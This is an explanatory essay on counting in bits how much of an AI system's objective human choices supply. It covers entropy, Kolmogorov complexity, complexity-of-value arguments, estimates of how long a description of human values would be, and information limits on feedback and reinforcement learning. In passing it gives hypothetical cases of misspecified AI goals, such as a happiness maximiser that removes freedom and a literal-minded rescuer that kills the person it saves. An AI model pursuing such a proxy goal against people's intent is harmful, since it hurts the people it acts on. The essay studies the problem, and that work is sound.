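# How much of an AI system's objective is set by human choices, measured in bits

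## What it means to count an objective in bits

An AI system's objective is the standard by which it ranks possible results and picks its actions. The people who build the system set part of that standard by writing code, choosing training data, and rewarding some answers over others. The rest comes from data that nobody inspected, the tendencies of the learning method, and chance. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have tried to measure this division in bits, the unit used for the size of a message or file. They ask how long a description of the right objective would have to be, how much of it human choices supply, and what determines the rest.

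Measuring in bits puts very different contributions to an AI system's objective on one scale. A line of code, a written rule and a thousand ratings of sample answers all rule out some of the objectives the system might have had, and the bit count measures how many. The count depends on which objectives were possible to begin with and how likely each was.

### Sixteen possible objectives

Suppose the objective of a system that plans routes for delivery vans can either count or ignore each of four things: speed, fuel, the drivers' rest, and noise at night. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible objectives, which we assume are equally likely before anyone makes a design choice. The company wants the one that counts all four things. Its designers make the system count speed, which leaves eight possibilities, and fuel, which leaves four. Nobody decides about rest or noise, so the training process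 settles each as if by a coin toss. The company therefore has a one-in-four chance of getting the objective it wants.

A bit is the information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. Picking one objective out of 16 takes four bits, because log₂ 16 = 4. If the designers supply two of those bits, 4 − 2 = 2 remain open, and the chance of getting the intended objective is 2⁻² = 1/4. Most arguments in this literature use the same subtraction, with far larger numbers and shakier assumptions.

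Each of the 16 objectives is a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call such a rule a reward function and distinguish two kinds. The true reward expresses what the designer wants but is too complex to write down, so the agent optimises a proxy reward that approximates it. For the vans, an objective that counts speed, fuel and rest but ignores noise is a proxy reward.

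A utility function is an idealised description of an AI system, since a chatbot contains no file that lists its preferences. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates two hypotheses that people often conflate: that the first AI with general ability will behave as if it maximised some utility function, and that AI systems will increasingly behave this way as they move well past the human level. If no utility function fits a system's behaviour, the system has no objective to count in bits.

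### The measures

The prior is the set of probabilities assigned to the possible objectives before counting any human choices. For the vans, each possible objective has a probability of 1/16.

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to identify the true possibility under a given prior. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, which gives 16 × 1/16 × 4 = 4 bits for the vans. An uneven prior has lower entropy. If one objective had a probability of one half and the other 15 shared the rest equally, the entropy would be ½ × 1 + ½ × 4.91, or about 2.95 bits.

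Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is how many bits of information Y gives about X. It equals the entropy of X minus the average entropy left in X once Y is known. Let X be the objective the company wants, as seen by someone who does not yet know it, and let Y be the designers' two choices. Then I(X;Y) = 4 − 2 = 2 bits. If the designers misread the company's wishes one time in ten, each choice gives only 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, so the total falls by almost half.

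KL divergence measures, in bits, how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Going from a probability of 1/16 on each of 16 objectives to 1/4 on each of four gives a divergence of 4 × 1/4 × log₂(¼ ÷ 1/16) = 2 bits. This number doesn't depend on whether the move is toward the right objective. If the designers had told the system to ignore speed and fuel, the divergence would still be two bits, but the probability of the right objective would be zero. Mutual information is the average KL divergence between the probabilities for one quantity before and after one learns another, as *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) explains.

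Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object, relative to a chosen programming language. It needs no prior. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones. A short loop prints it, and the only part of the program that grows with the string is the number 10,000, which takes about 13 bits (log₂ 10,000). A record of 10,000 coin tosses almost always needs about 10,000 bits. The definition extends to functions, including utility functions, where the complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes the function's values to any requested precision.

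This measure has two limitations for counting values. First, switching to another programming language can change the answer by a constant, so Grünwald and Vitányi write that a statement that one particular object has complexity *b* "is not very meaningful". Second, no program can compute the complexity of every object. File compressors such as gzip give upper estimates, but there is no general way to tell how close these are.

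Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity can differ greatly for the same thing. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, although each message may be arbitrarily complex. The van example has the same gap. Four bits pick out an objective only because somebody has already written the list of 16. Stating in code what counts as enough rest for a driver might take thousands of bits, and a count that starts from the finished list omits all of them. Grünwald and Vitányi also report a theorem that bounds the gap. If a program can compute the prior, the average Kolmogorov complexity of the possibilities exceeds the entropy by at most the complexity of the prior, plus a constant. The bits omitted by assuming a list are therefore part of the description of that list.

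The number of bits needed to describe an objective also depends on the receiver's computing power. *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* points out that someone with unlimited computing power could recover values from just a few bits, since very simple physical laws ultimately generate both the training data and the values. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* says that, in practice, the length that matters is that of a description a realistic AI could understand and use. Any estimate of the description length of human values therefore has to state how much computing the receiver may use.

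### Bits needed, bits supplied and the remainder

With these measures, we can generalize the subtraction for the vans to a rule that the bits needed equal the bits supplied plus the bits remaining. Lu and colleagues use this rule for an agent that learns about its environment. The entropy of the environment is the number of bits to learn, the mutual information between the environment and the agent's history is the number the agent can expect to have learned, and the difference is the number left to learn. The algebra holds for any unknown, including an objective, although Lu and colleagues do not apply it to objectives.

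Their examples show how large the first term can get. An agent that will face one of K known arcade games needs at most log₂ K bits to identify its environment. For a robot that might work in any physical setting, the number is intractable, and for quantities that vary continuously, it is typically infinite. A utility function that assigns exact real numbers to outcomes typically needs infinitely many bits too. "Bits needed" therefore has to mean the bits needed for an objective that is good enough, by a standard that somebody has to set.

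Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of bits a designer must supply. Suppose the designer puts everything the agent will learn about the true reward into a message of *k* bits, and the agent builds its proxy reward from that message. Then *k* must be at least the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, because processing a message cannot add information about its subject. If the message's length can vary with its content, the lower bound on its average length is slightly smaller. For example, a proxy that carries 1,000 bits about the true reward needs a message of about 989 bits on average. The message can be code, a set of written principles or a data set. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a network learns to predict their choices. A thousand such choices fit into 1,000 bits, so the choices alone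 cannot convey more than 1,000 bits about what people want, however large the network.

The unspecified remainder is the part of the system's objective that human choices leave open. It differs from the information still missing about the *intended* objective, though both are two bits in the van example. If the designers settle rest and noise by guessing, human choices fix the whole objective, so the unspecified remainder falls to zero. But the guesses add no information about what the company wants, and the chance that the objective is right is still one in four.

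The chance of success is 2 to the power of minus the remainder only when the remaining objectives are equally likely and exactly one of them is acceptable. Both conditions hold for the vans' four remaining objectives.

Suppose first that training produces one of the four remaining objectives with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The entropy of the remainder is then about 1.36 bits, and the formula gives a 39% chance of success. The real chance is 70% if the most probable objective is the right one and 10% if it is a wrong one. Uneven odds like these are normal. *random utility function*, for instance, describes a prior over utility functions in which shorter programs are more likely, with each extra bit of length halving the probability. Which prior describes real training is a separate question.

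Now suppose that the four objectives are equally likely but the company would accept noise at night. Two objectives are then acceptable, so the chance of getting an acceptable one is one half. The number of acceptable objectives can matter far more when many bits are open. With 100 bits open, the chance is about 8 in 10³¹ if only one objective is acceptable, but 1 in 32 if 2⁹⁵ of the 2¹⁰⁰ remaining objectives are.

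A better count therefore starts from the size of the acceptable set. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a measure of this type in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It divides the number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved by the number of all outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* takes the negative logarithm to turn this fraction into bits, so reaching the second best of eight outcomes counts as −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. For objectives, the equivalent is the negative logarithm of the total prior probability of the acceptable objectives. If that probability is 1 in 1,024, designers have to narrow the possibilities by ten bits, even if a complete description of any one acceptable objective takes millions of bits.

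### Chosen bits, informative bits and bits that matter

Bits chosen by a person need not carry any information about human values. Training a neural network usually starts from random numbers, which are generated from a number called a seed. An engineer who types in a 32-bit seed makes a 32-bit choice that may well affect what the system ends up pursuing, but the choice contains no information about what anyone wants. Marklund and colleagues describe the extreme case, a reward model that is just a randomly initialised network without any human feedback. Its mutual information with the true reward is zero, and an agent that optimises it pursues an essentially arbitrary goal. If an engineer instead trains 1,024 copies from different seeds and keeps the one that behaves best, the choice can supply up to ten bits about human wishes, because it now depends on them.

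Training text such as recipes, court judgments and complaints on the internet also contains a good deal of information about what humans care about, though few of the people who wrote it meant to shape an AI system. Whether to count that information as "human choices" depends partly on the counting convention, because the designers chose to include the text but did not choose most of what it says.

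Bits also differ in how much they affect the outcome. If the vans only run by day, the setting for night noise is a real bit about the company's wishes, but it changes nothing. In other cases, a few bits can determine the whole outcome. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has only 950 bytes of an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness. The missing 50 bytes might contain the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the result, in which case the AI could create none of the value rather than 95% of it. This thought experiment shows only that a share of the bits need not translate into the same share of the value.

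The number of bits supplied is a minimum on what designers must provide, but it doesn't measure how good the resulting objective is. An objective that is the exact opposite of the true reward has full mutual information with it, since anyone could recover the true reward by changing the sign. Yet Marklund and colleagues expect that an agent with this objective would typically do far worse than one whose objective has nothing to do with human wishes.

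### Where the framing comes from

The idea that human values take many bits to specify goes back to Yudkowsky's essays. *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) argues against proposals to give a superintelligent machine one simple goal. It claims that humans have many values with high Kolmogorov complexity, and that one should no more expect to compress a morality into a simple utility function than to compress a large computer file to ten bits. *Value is Fragile* (2009) adds that losing even one component of human values can ruin the whole. Its best-known example is a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, and so replays a single optimised experience until the end of time.

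*Complexity of value* later set out the position as three propositions: human values consist of many independent facts, no simple principle generates those facts, and small errors in them destroy most of the value. Yudkowsky supports the second with a counting argument. Fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. The true share is much smaller, at most about one in 2⁸⁰, because ten bytes are 80 bits. But the argument concerns random strings, and human values did not arise at random. The digits of π, for example, also look patternless, yet a short program prints them. Yudkowsky grants that no central demonstration shows that every simple proposal must fail, but the counting argument gives a reason to expect failure before looking at the details.

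John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, put the idea in a form that fits the accounting above. He described the central challenge of alignment as getting enough bits of information about human values to narrow a search space to solutions compatible with them. On this view, the details of the AI hardly matter. Designers face a huge space of possible systems, and each bit of information halves that space.

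One critic objected that information only sets an upper limit on what one can achieve. A fast connection to someone who speaks another language can carry many bits without achieving anything, and similarly, developers might know a great deal about human values without knowing how to give an AI any particular goal. Wentworth replied that bits which cannot narrow the search are not information about values in the relevant sense, and that the hard part is getting bits that really are about human values. This reply preserves the definition, but it means that one can't count the bits supplied from the size of a data set without knowing what the training process does with it.

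There is no agreed way to count an objective in bits, and recent papers measure at different points. Marklund and colleagues count how much information the finished proxy carries about the true reward. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models human feedback in two steps. People first compress their values into judgments, then express those judgments as ratings or choices, and whichever step has less capacity limits how much information gets through. A rater who can distinguish eight levels of quality but has only two buttons passes on at most one bit per item. The paper treats forming judgments as the usual bottleneck. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) puts human feedback at roughly one to two bits per comparison. Its theory predicts how the amount of communication that alignment requires should scale with the mismatch in capacity between a person and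 a more capable AI, but it gives no number for a large language model because the formula's inputs are still unknown.

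## How long a description human values need

Nobody has measured how long a description of human values would have to be. Yudkowsky's complexity-of-value thesis is that the description would be long, so any goal short enough to write by hand would lead to bad results. He makes this claim about an AI that must be complete when its programmers finish it and that learns nothing more by observing humans.

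### The thesis and its conditions

Yudkowsky starts from the moral philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom, peace and adventure. People often try to shorten such a list by treating one item as a means to another. For example, freedom makes people happier, so perhaps it matters only for that reason. Yudkowsky tests such reductions by looking for a better means to the same end. A weak agent that cared only about happiness might give people a little more freedom, but a powerful one would produce a huge number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom. Anyone who objects to that result values freedom apart from the happiness it brings.

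A long list of values could still have a short description if each item took only one line of code. Yudkowsky answers that many of the items have no short definition that separates their valuable forms from their worthless ones. He imagines someone explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a simulated world. Each correction rules out something that the earlier ones allowed, so each adds bits to the description.

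He thinks factual reasoning, by contrast, does have a simple core. Evolution selected humans for finding fruit and avoiding snakes, yet humans later worked out general relativity. They could do this because a few rules, such as preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, work almost everywhere. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well in many training situations may still behave badly in a new one.

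Some people doubt that values are this complex. In *Open Thread June 2010, Part 3* (2010), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called multifoliaterose argued that only the experiences of sentient beings matter. Two principles might then cover much of morality: one state is better for a person than another if they would prefer it whichever of the two they were in, and the moral option is the one you would choose if you had to live the lives of everyone involved. Another commenter, khafra, replied that many people do not want to be put into a blissful state, even if they know they would like it once there. The two principles are short partly because they refer to people's preferences, which a machine would have to get from somewhere else to apply them.

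The thesis does not cover indirect goals, such as an instruction to find out what people want and then do it. Such an instruction could be short, because it would not have to describe what people want. But Yudkowsky notes that nobody currently knows a simple rule that takes in observations of humans and returns their true values.

The thesis also depends on a limit on computing, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. Yudkowsky considers a machine with 100 internal states that re-runs whole evolutionary histories until it finds a species similar to humanity, then outputs that species' values. With two symbols, the machine's full instruction table would take only about 1,700 bits, so if it existed, human values would have low Kolmogorov complexity. Yudkowsky excludes it because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing and would create and discard billions of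 sentient species. He claims that there is no short specification that people could reliably identify and use by feasible and acceptable methods. This is more plausible than the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, but it is also harder to test, because what counts as feasible changes with technology.

### Estimates from genomes and books

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about alignment, estimated the length of a description of human values in *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*. His figures are Fermi estimates, meant to be right only to the nearest power of ten. He writes the sizes in "Mb" and "Gb", but his final range shows that he means megabytes and gigabytes, with eight bits to the byte.

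| Material | Size | What the reader must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Genomes of humans and food crops, with some chemistry and climate data | about 10 gigabytes | enough computing to simulate human societies |
| 100 textbooks on each of 100 subjects | 100 gigabytes to 1 terabyte | an understanding of human texts |
| Books on zookeeping and veterinary medicine for one species | 100 megabytes to 1 gigabyte | an understanding of human texts and human-level competence |
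| What parents learn about raising children | about 100 megabytes | an ability to simulate human reactions |

If computing is unlimited, the genomes give an upper bound on how long a description of human values needs to be. A program could simulate human bodies and then whole societies from the DNA, and study the simulated people until their values were clear. The shortest program that outputs human values can't be longer than this one, which contains the genomes and the instructions for the research.

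Human DNA fills less than a tenth of the ten gigabytes Dearnaley allows, and the rest is for the crops and the other data. Each DNA base pair is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, so it takes 6.2 billion bits, or roughly 0.8 gigabytes. Dearnaley later describes the bound as about the size of the human genome, which puts it closer to one gigabyte. He adds that even this may be ten or a hundred times too high, because much DNA has little effect and because the genomes of all viable intelligent species would have some features in common.

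The bound omits history and social context, as Dearnaley says. SilasBarta, a commenter in the 2010 discussion, thought a description of human values would have to specify the genes, the early environment and humanity's exact place in history. The bound also assumes that the instructions for studying the simulated people are short compared with the genome. Nobody has written those instructions, and they would have to include a rule for inferring humans' values from observations of them, which Yudkowsky says is missing.

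An AI only somewhat more capable than people could not use a genome in this way, so Dearnaley bases his estimate for it on books. His high estimate is for an AI that people could trust with a task such as curing cancer, because it knows which trade-offs they would accept. He allows it 10,000 books of 1,000 pages each, on subjects from medicine to sociology. He puts their text at 100 gigabytes, or 10,000 bytes per page. A page of plain text has perhaps 3,000 characters, so this is high even for uncompressed text. Illustrations raise the estimate to a terabyte.

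The low estimates are based on examples of people who already look after others. Zookeepers keep most species alive and breed many of them without analysing a genome. Dearnaley thinks an AI with human-level competence could do the same for one species after reading 20 long books. He concedes that zoo animals do not live very well and that some species hardly breed in captivity. But he considers a zoo far better than extinction, and humans, unlike zoo animals, could tell the AI what was wrong.

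Dearnaley bases his estimate for parents on the observation that a handful of good books, around ten megabytes, can noticeably improve how people raise children. He guesses that everything parents have learned comes to ten times as much. Parents also have an inborn ability to imagine how other people will react. As a substitute, Dearnaley gives the AI a large language model that it can query about how people would feel in various conditions. He does not count the size of that model, since developers would build it anyway.

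Dearnaley's overall range is 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes, or about 800 million to 8 trillion bits, which would fit on a USB stick. The ends differ by a factor of 10,000, partly because they describe different levels of success. Apart from the genome bound, his figures are estimates of how much an AI needs at the start to have a reasonable chance of learning the rest safely. He suspects a complete account of human values would be vast in any usable format. None of his figures is a minimum, because even if 20 books are enough, two might be too. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy do prove a lower bound, but under quite different assumptions.

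### What the reader already has

The books would be useless to a machine that could not read. Conditional complexity makes this dependence exact. The conditional complexity of *x* given *y*, written K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when it receives *y* as an input. The saving from having *y* is the information the two share. *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) gives this as

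I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

where K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that produces both. Apart from small correction terms, K(x|y) = K(x) − I(x : y). This is the counterpart of mutual information for individual objects.

Suppose a novel takes five million bits to describe on its own. A reader whose digital library already contains the novel needs only its catalogue number, perhaps 30 bits. That is enough because the library holds nearly all the novel's information, though the novel itself is no simpler. The catalogue number is a pointer, a short description that picks out something the reader already has.

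The same calculation shrinks Dearnaley's high estimate. If the AI has a library of 100 million books, naming one of them takes about 27 bits, so a list of his 10,000 textbooks takes 270,000 bits, or about 34 kilobytes, instead of 100 gigabytes. He suggests something similar himself, a bibliography of trusted texts plus a program that translates between human concepts and the AI's own. Nobody knows how long that program would be. Dearnaley expects much of it to come from ordinary work on making AI systems understand documents, because an AI that could not use the internet would be far less capable. A commenter on his essay expects the remaining description of human values to be much shorter given a snapshot of the whole internet, and thinks this is the more relevant number for an AI whose goals come partly from such data.

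A pointer also has to pick out the right thing. Simplicity theory, as Telecom Paris presents it, measures complexity relative to everything an observer knows and can do. Describing something as a window takes little information, but singling out one particular window takes much more because it looks like all the others. Human values have many lookalikes in internet text, such as what people say they value, what they praise in public, and what they spend money on. The phrase "human values" is short, but the length of the description also includes the bits needed to distinguish the intended meaning from these alternatives.

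When developers train a language model to write bad code, it may also start to give false medical advice and praise Hitler. A commenter on *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* writes that one or a few directions in the model's internal activity often control this change. Such a direction might stand for "good" and "evil" in general, which would make it a very short pointer to human values. Another commenter objects that a model probably has only one or a few directions for "elephant" too, yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number. The number works only because the rest of the model already represents elephants.

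The first commenter accepted this and based the estimate on the whole network instead of the direction. Some models have eight billion parameters, which take up eight gigabytes at one byte each. If such a model contains a decent approximation of human ideas of goodness, eight gigabytes are enough to describe that approximation, and probably far more than enough, since the model also stores much else. This figure is within Dearnaley's range and, unlike the genome bound, requires no more computing than running the model. The estimate's weak point is the assumption that the approximation is decent, which the commenter judged rather than measured.

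Extra bits help only if they are about values and developers can use them, as the exchange between Wentworth and his critic brought out. In the comments on *Fake Utility Functions*, one example is a machine told to get grandma out of a burning house. If it knows only the literal meaning of the words, it might use an ejector seat and kill her. One commenter argues that a machine whose goal is to interpret instructions correctly would ask about anything unclear, so its makers would not have to load a complete morality in advance. But another comment points out that an AI can understand something without being motivated to act on it. A short pointer to values therefore reduces the bits needed only if the designers can make the AI's objective follow what the pointer refers to.

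### How close is close enough

Yudkowsky uses a phone number to explain why an almost complete description might be worthless. If you dial nine of a friend's ten digits correctly, you don't reach someone who is 90% similar to your friend. A ten-digit number takes about 33 bits to specify. If exactly one digit is wrong and you don't know which, the correct number could be any of 90 (ten positions, with nine alternatives for each), so you are missing about 6.5 bits.

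SilasBarta counted the same way in an exchange with a commenter called timtyler in *Open Thread June 2010, Part 3*. timtyler suggested that the goal of having as many grandchildren as possible comes fairly close to human values. SilasBarta replied that an approximation should come within about ten bits of the true answer, and that this one was perhaps 500 bits away. timtyler found the standard absurdly strict, since ten bits is little more than one character of text. SilasBarta explained that he meant ten bits missing from the description, as when it has 100 of the 110 bits it needs. Ten missing bits leave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely candidates, including the right one, while 500 missing bits leave about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

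They also disagreed about what information the machine already has. timtyler argued that nobody needs to describe the environment to a machine that shares it with us. SilasBarta answered that, because of this shared environment, a second person's values take few extra bits to describe once the machine has the first person's, but the first person's values still have to be supplied. In the terms above, the conditional complexity of one human's values given another's may be small while the complexity of either remains large. Neither commenter calculated the figures of ten and 500 bits, so the exchange is useful mainly for its definition of closeness.

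By that definition, a description can be nearly all correct and still be many bits short. Suppose a description is 100 megabytes long, Dearnaley's lowest estimate, and 99.9% of its bits are right. The other 0.1% comes to 800,000 wrong bits. If they are scattered at random, specifying their positions takes about nine million bits, so the description is that many bits short and would fail SilasBarta's standard.

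Whether a ten-bit shortfall matters depends on what those bits affect. timtyler remarked that nobody much cares whether Jim prefers strawberry jam to raspberry. If the 1,024 candidates differ only in such preferences, any of them will do, but the shortfall is far too large if half of them allow a world without conscious beings.

Dearnaley replies to the phone-number analogy that the digits of a phone number reveal almost nothing about the person who answers, whereas he expects a sensibly organised description of values to have a few essentials and a great many details. A doctor who has learned 99.99% of a medical textbook is still dangerous if the missing part leads them to treat colds with large doses of strychnine, but most errors in the book would do much less harm. In an airliner, faults in some systems are likely to cause a crash, but faults in most parts of the seats, galley and lighting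 are not.

He also guesses how accurate real carers are. Bad parents might be right about 90% of parenting, while a zookeeper who was right about only 90% of zookeeping would soon kill the animals. He thinks accuracy beyond 99% separates good carers from perfect ones. These percentages are impressions, and they are based on sentences of advice rather than bits. But they support his narrower point that it would be a strange coincidence if every possible 0.1% of human values mattered equally.

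Dearnaley's optimism depends on getting the essentials right and on the AI being cautious, continuing to learn about human values, and not pushing society far outside familiar conditions before it understands them well. He also grants that engineering near physical limits and contests with an intelligent opponent leave much less room for error. *But exactly how complex and fragile* also treats fragility as a matter of degree, and compares how fast people can correct an AI's values with how fast its influence grows. On this view, the number of correct bits is not enough to determine how fragile values are, because the same error may be harmless in a slow, correctable system and disastrous in a fast one.

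### A case for a shorter description

*value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* argues that human values can be learned from behaviour only if they are fairly simple, in the sense that they vary along only a few dimensions. It proposes an evolutionary reason for this simplicity. If motivation passes through a few narrow channels in the brain, a small genetic change can alter one kind of behaviour without disturbing the rest. Compressing many concerns into so few signals would also make human values inconsistent.

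The argument uses a formula by Abbeel and Ng for learning from demonstrations. In their set-up, an expert acts, and a learner tries to do as well by the expert's unknown reward, which is a weighted sum of *k* known features. The number of demonstrations that suffices is

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

Here ε is the tolerated error, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and γ sets how far ahead the expert plans. The example uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With γ = 0.99, which corresponds to planning about 100 steps ahead, (ε(1 − γ))² is one millionth. For *k* = 1,000, the formula gives 2 billion × 10.6, or about 21 billion demonstrations. For *k* = 10, it gives 20 million × 6, or about 120 million. That is nearly 180 times fewer, which the essay rounds to 200. If the expert plans only ten steps ahead, both demonstration counts are 100 times smaller.

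The essay concludes that if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, "we are doomed". But the formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, not a minimum, and another method might need far fewer. The essay's author claims confidence in the direction of the argument but not in its numbers. The comparison still shows how strongly this guarantee depends on *k*.

The formula also doesn't count the bits needed to describe the features. If one of the ten features is "the people involved are treated fairly", the learner estimates only one weight for it, but a program that recognises fair treatment could be very long. As in the objection about elephants, few dimensions do not imply a short description. The same objection applies to an experiment that the essay cites, in which four components of a language model's internal activity reproduced nearly all of the effect of training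 it on human preferences. Four components can steer a model that already represents the relevant concepts, so the result concerns conditional complexity, given that model.

A further objection comes from an estimate by the researcher Steven Byrnes, mentioned in the essay, that the brainstem's steering system amounts to thousands of lines of pseudocode. At 50 characters a line, 5,000 lines would be 250 kilobytes, or 1/400 of Dearnaley's lowest figure. But a commenter points out that a short reward function does not limit the length of the values a mind acquires under it, because those values also depend on the mind's experiences. A child's inborn drives may fit into 250 kilobytes, but what the child comes to care about also depends on parents, friends and culture.

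The essay proposes asking people to compare pairs of options that involve values, and measuring how well a growing number of answers predicts the rest. If about ten dimensions are enough, the predictions should stop improving much after roughly 150 comparisons. This test would show how many answers it takes to place a person along those dimensions, but not how many bits it takes to describe the dimensions to a machine that doesn't already have them.

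## How much information human choices supply

People shape an AI system's objective by writing instructions, comparing or ranking answers, rewarding success on practice tasks, and deciding which trained version to release. Each of these channels can carry a limited number of bits about what people want, and for most of them the limit is low.

### Why the message limits the objective

The ceilings follow from the data processing inequality, the theorem behind Marklund and colleagues' lower bound on the designer's message. Let X be what people want, Y everything they tell the system, and Z the objective that training produces from Y. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

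I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

If Y is a message of *k* bits, the finished objective therefore contains at most *k* bits about what people want.

Suppose a network learns a company's wishes from three yes/no answers. There are eight possible sets of answers. If training involves no randomness, it can produce at most eight different objectives, however large the network is. Random starting values allow more objectives but add no information about the company's wishes.

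The proof splits the information that Y and Z jointly give about X in two ways:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X once Y is known. It is zero because Z depends on X only through Y. The term I(X;Y|Z) can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;Y).

The inequality applies only if human wishes have no other route into the system. Language models have another route in pretraining, where they learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. If P is the pretrained model, the limit on the finished objective becomes I(X;P) + *k*, where *k* is the most that the designers' message can add to what the model already contains.

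Two messages of *k*₁ and *k*₂ bits can together carry at most *k*₁ + *k*₂ bits. We can therefore list the maximum for each channel on its own line and add them up.

### Written rules, comparisons and rankings

Developers may describe the behaviour they want in a document, often called a constitution or a model specification. Its information content is roughly the number of characters times the entropy of English per character.

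Language models provide an estimate of that entropy. They process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), GPT-4 has about 100,000 distinct tokens, so specifying one takes about 16 bits if nothing is known about their frequency. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and a well-trained model that also uses the preceding text needs only about three. An English token has around four characters, so this is about 0.75 bits per character, or one bit if rounded up to leave some margin.

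Ordinary prose averages about one bit of information per character, so a specification of 150,000 characters (around 25,000 words) contains about 150,000 bits, or 19 kilobytes. Unusual text can contain more, up to the size of the file, which at the typical eight bits per character is 1.2 million bits.

Written rules shape the objective more per bit than the other channels do because the model has already learned the language. The instruction "Be honest" has nine characters and so contains about nine bits, but like any pointer, it works only on a model that already has the concept.

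When a person picks the better of two answers, the choice carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only if both answers were equally likely to win. If the training process could already predict the choice with 90% confidence, the choice carries 0.47 bits. Letting people declare a tie raises the maximum to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

A ranking of *K* answers carries at most log₂(*K*!) bits, because *K* answers can be ordered in *K*! ways. Four answers have 24 possible orders, which gives 4.6 bits, and nine answers have 362,880, which gives 18.5 bits. Developers can break a ranking of nine into 36 pairs and train on each pair, but counting each pair as one bit would give nearly twice the maximum, because many of the comparisons follow from others. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, comparing A with C adds no information.

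### Rewards for practice tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high rewards. If the reward only records success or failure, each attempt supplies at most one bit, and it supplies a full bit only when the model succeeds 50% of the time. A model that succeeds 99% of the time gets about 0.08 bits per attempt, and one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts gets about 0.01.

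At most one bit per episode is very little compared with pretraining, where every token provides something to learn. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative took 10,000 tokens as a plausible episode length for the reasoning models of that time, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For agents that work on longer tasks, it guessed a million tokens per episode, or a millionth of a bit per token. At three bits per token, pretraining supplies 30,000 times as much information per token in the first case and three million times as much in the second. The essay gives a looser range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times.

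These figures are upper limits, and the essay notes that a model may learn much less. It adds that the usefulness of a bit depends on its content. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment hardly matters for anything. Developers can also give partial credit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but according to the essay, a model probably couldn't extract more than a few useful ones.

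*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) makes the same comparison and describes it as puzzling that reinforcement learning works. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* provides some evidence that the method needs few bits. LoRA leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. For reinforcement learning, even very small adapters worked as well as training the whole model, as Thinking Machines had expected on information-theoretic grounds. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a software library used in such training, repeats the reasoning and puts the information at roughly one bit per episode.

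But the experiment is too coarse to confirm that number. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at each of 10,000 maths problems. At one bit per attempt, the rewards carry at most 320,000 bits. For a model with eight billion parameters, the smallest adapter of this kind has about three million parameters, which can hold 48 million bits at 16 bits each. That is 150 times the necessary room, so the adapter would work just as well if each attempt carried ten bits.

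Rewards also differ in how much they reveal about what people want. A person may grade each attempt, but often a program does, for example by running tests on the model's code. By the data processing inequality, the program's rewards can't carry more information about what its author wanted than the program itself does. For a program of 2,000 characters, that is at most 16,000 bits, even if it gives ten million rewards. The rest of the information in the rewards is about which answers pass, and it mostly makes the model more capable.

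### Choosing among trained models

Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best one. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove a ceiling for this channel. Let C be the collection of N candidates, K the number of the chosen one, and V the standard by which somebody judges them. Then

I(V;C_K | C) ≤ I(V;K | C) ≤ H(K | C) ≤ log₂ N.

Someone who already has all N candidates needs only the number K to know which one the developers kept. By the data processing inequality, the kept candidate therefore adds no more information about the standard than K does. That information can't exceed the entropy of K, which is at most log₂ N bits because K has N possible values. Choosing among eight runs thus adds at most three bits about the standard.

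The lemma covers only the choice itself. If the developers read the detailed scores of all eight runs and then redesign the training, the scores supply additional information, which can be much more than three bits. Repeated choices add up, so ten rounds with eight candidates each can supply 30 bits.

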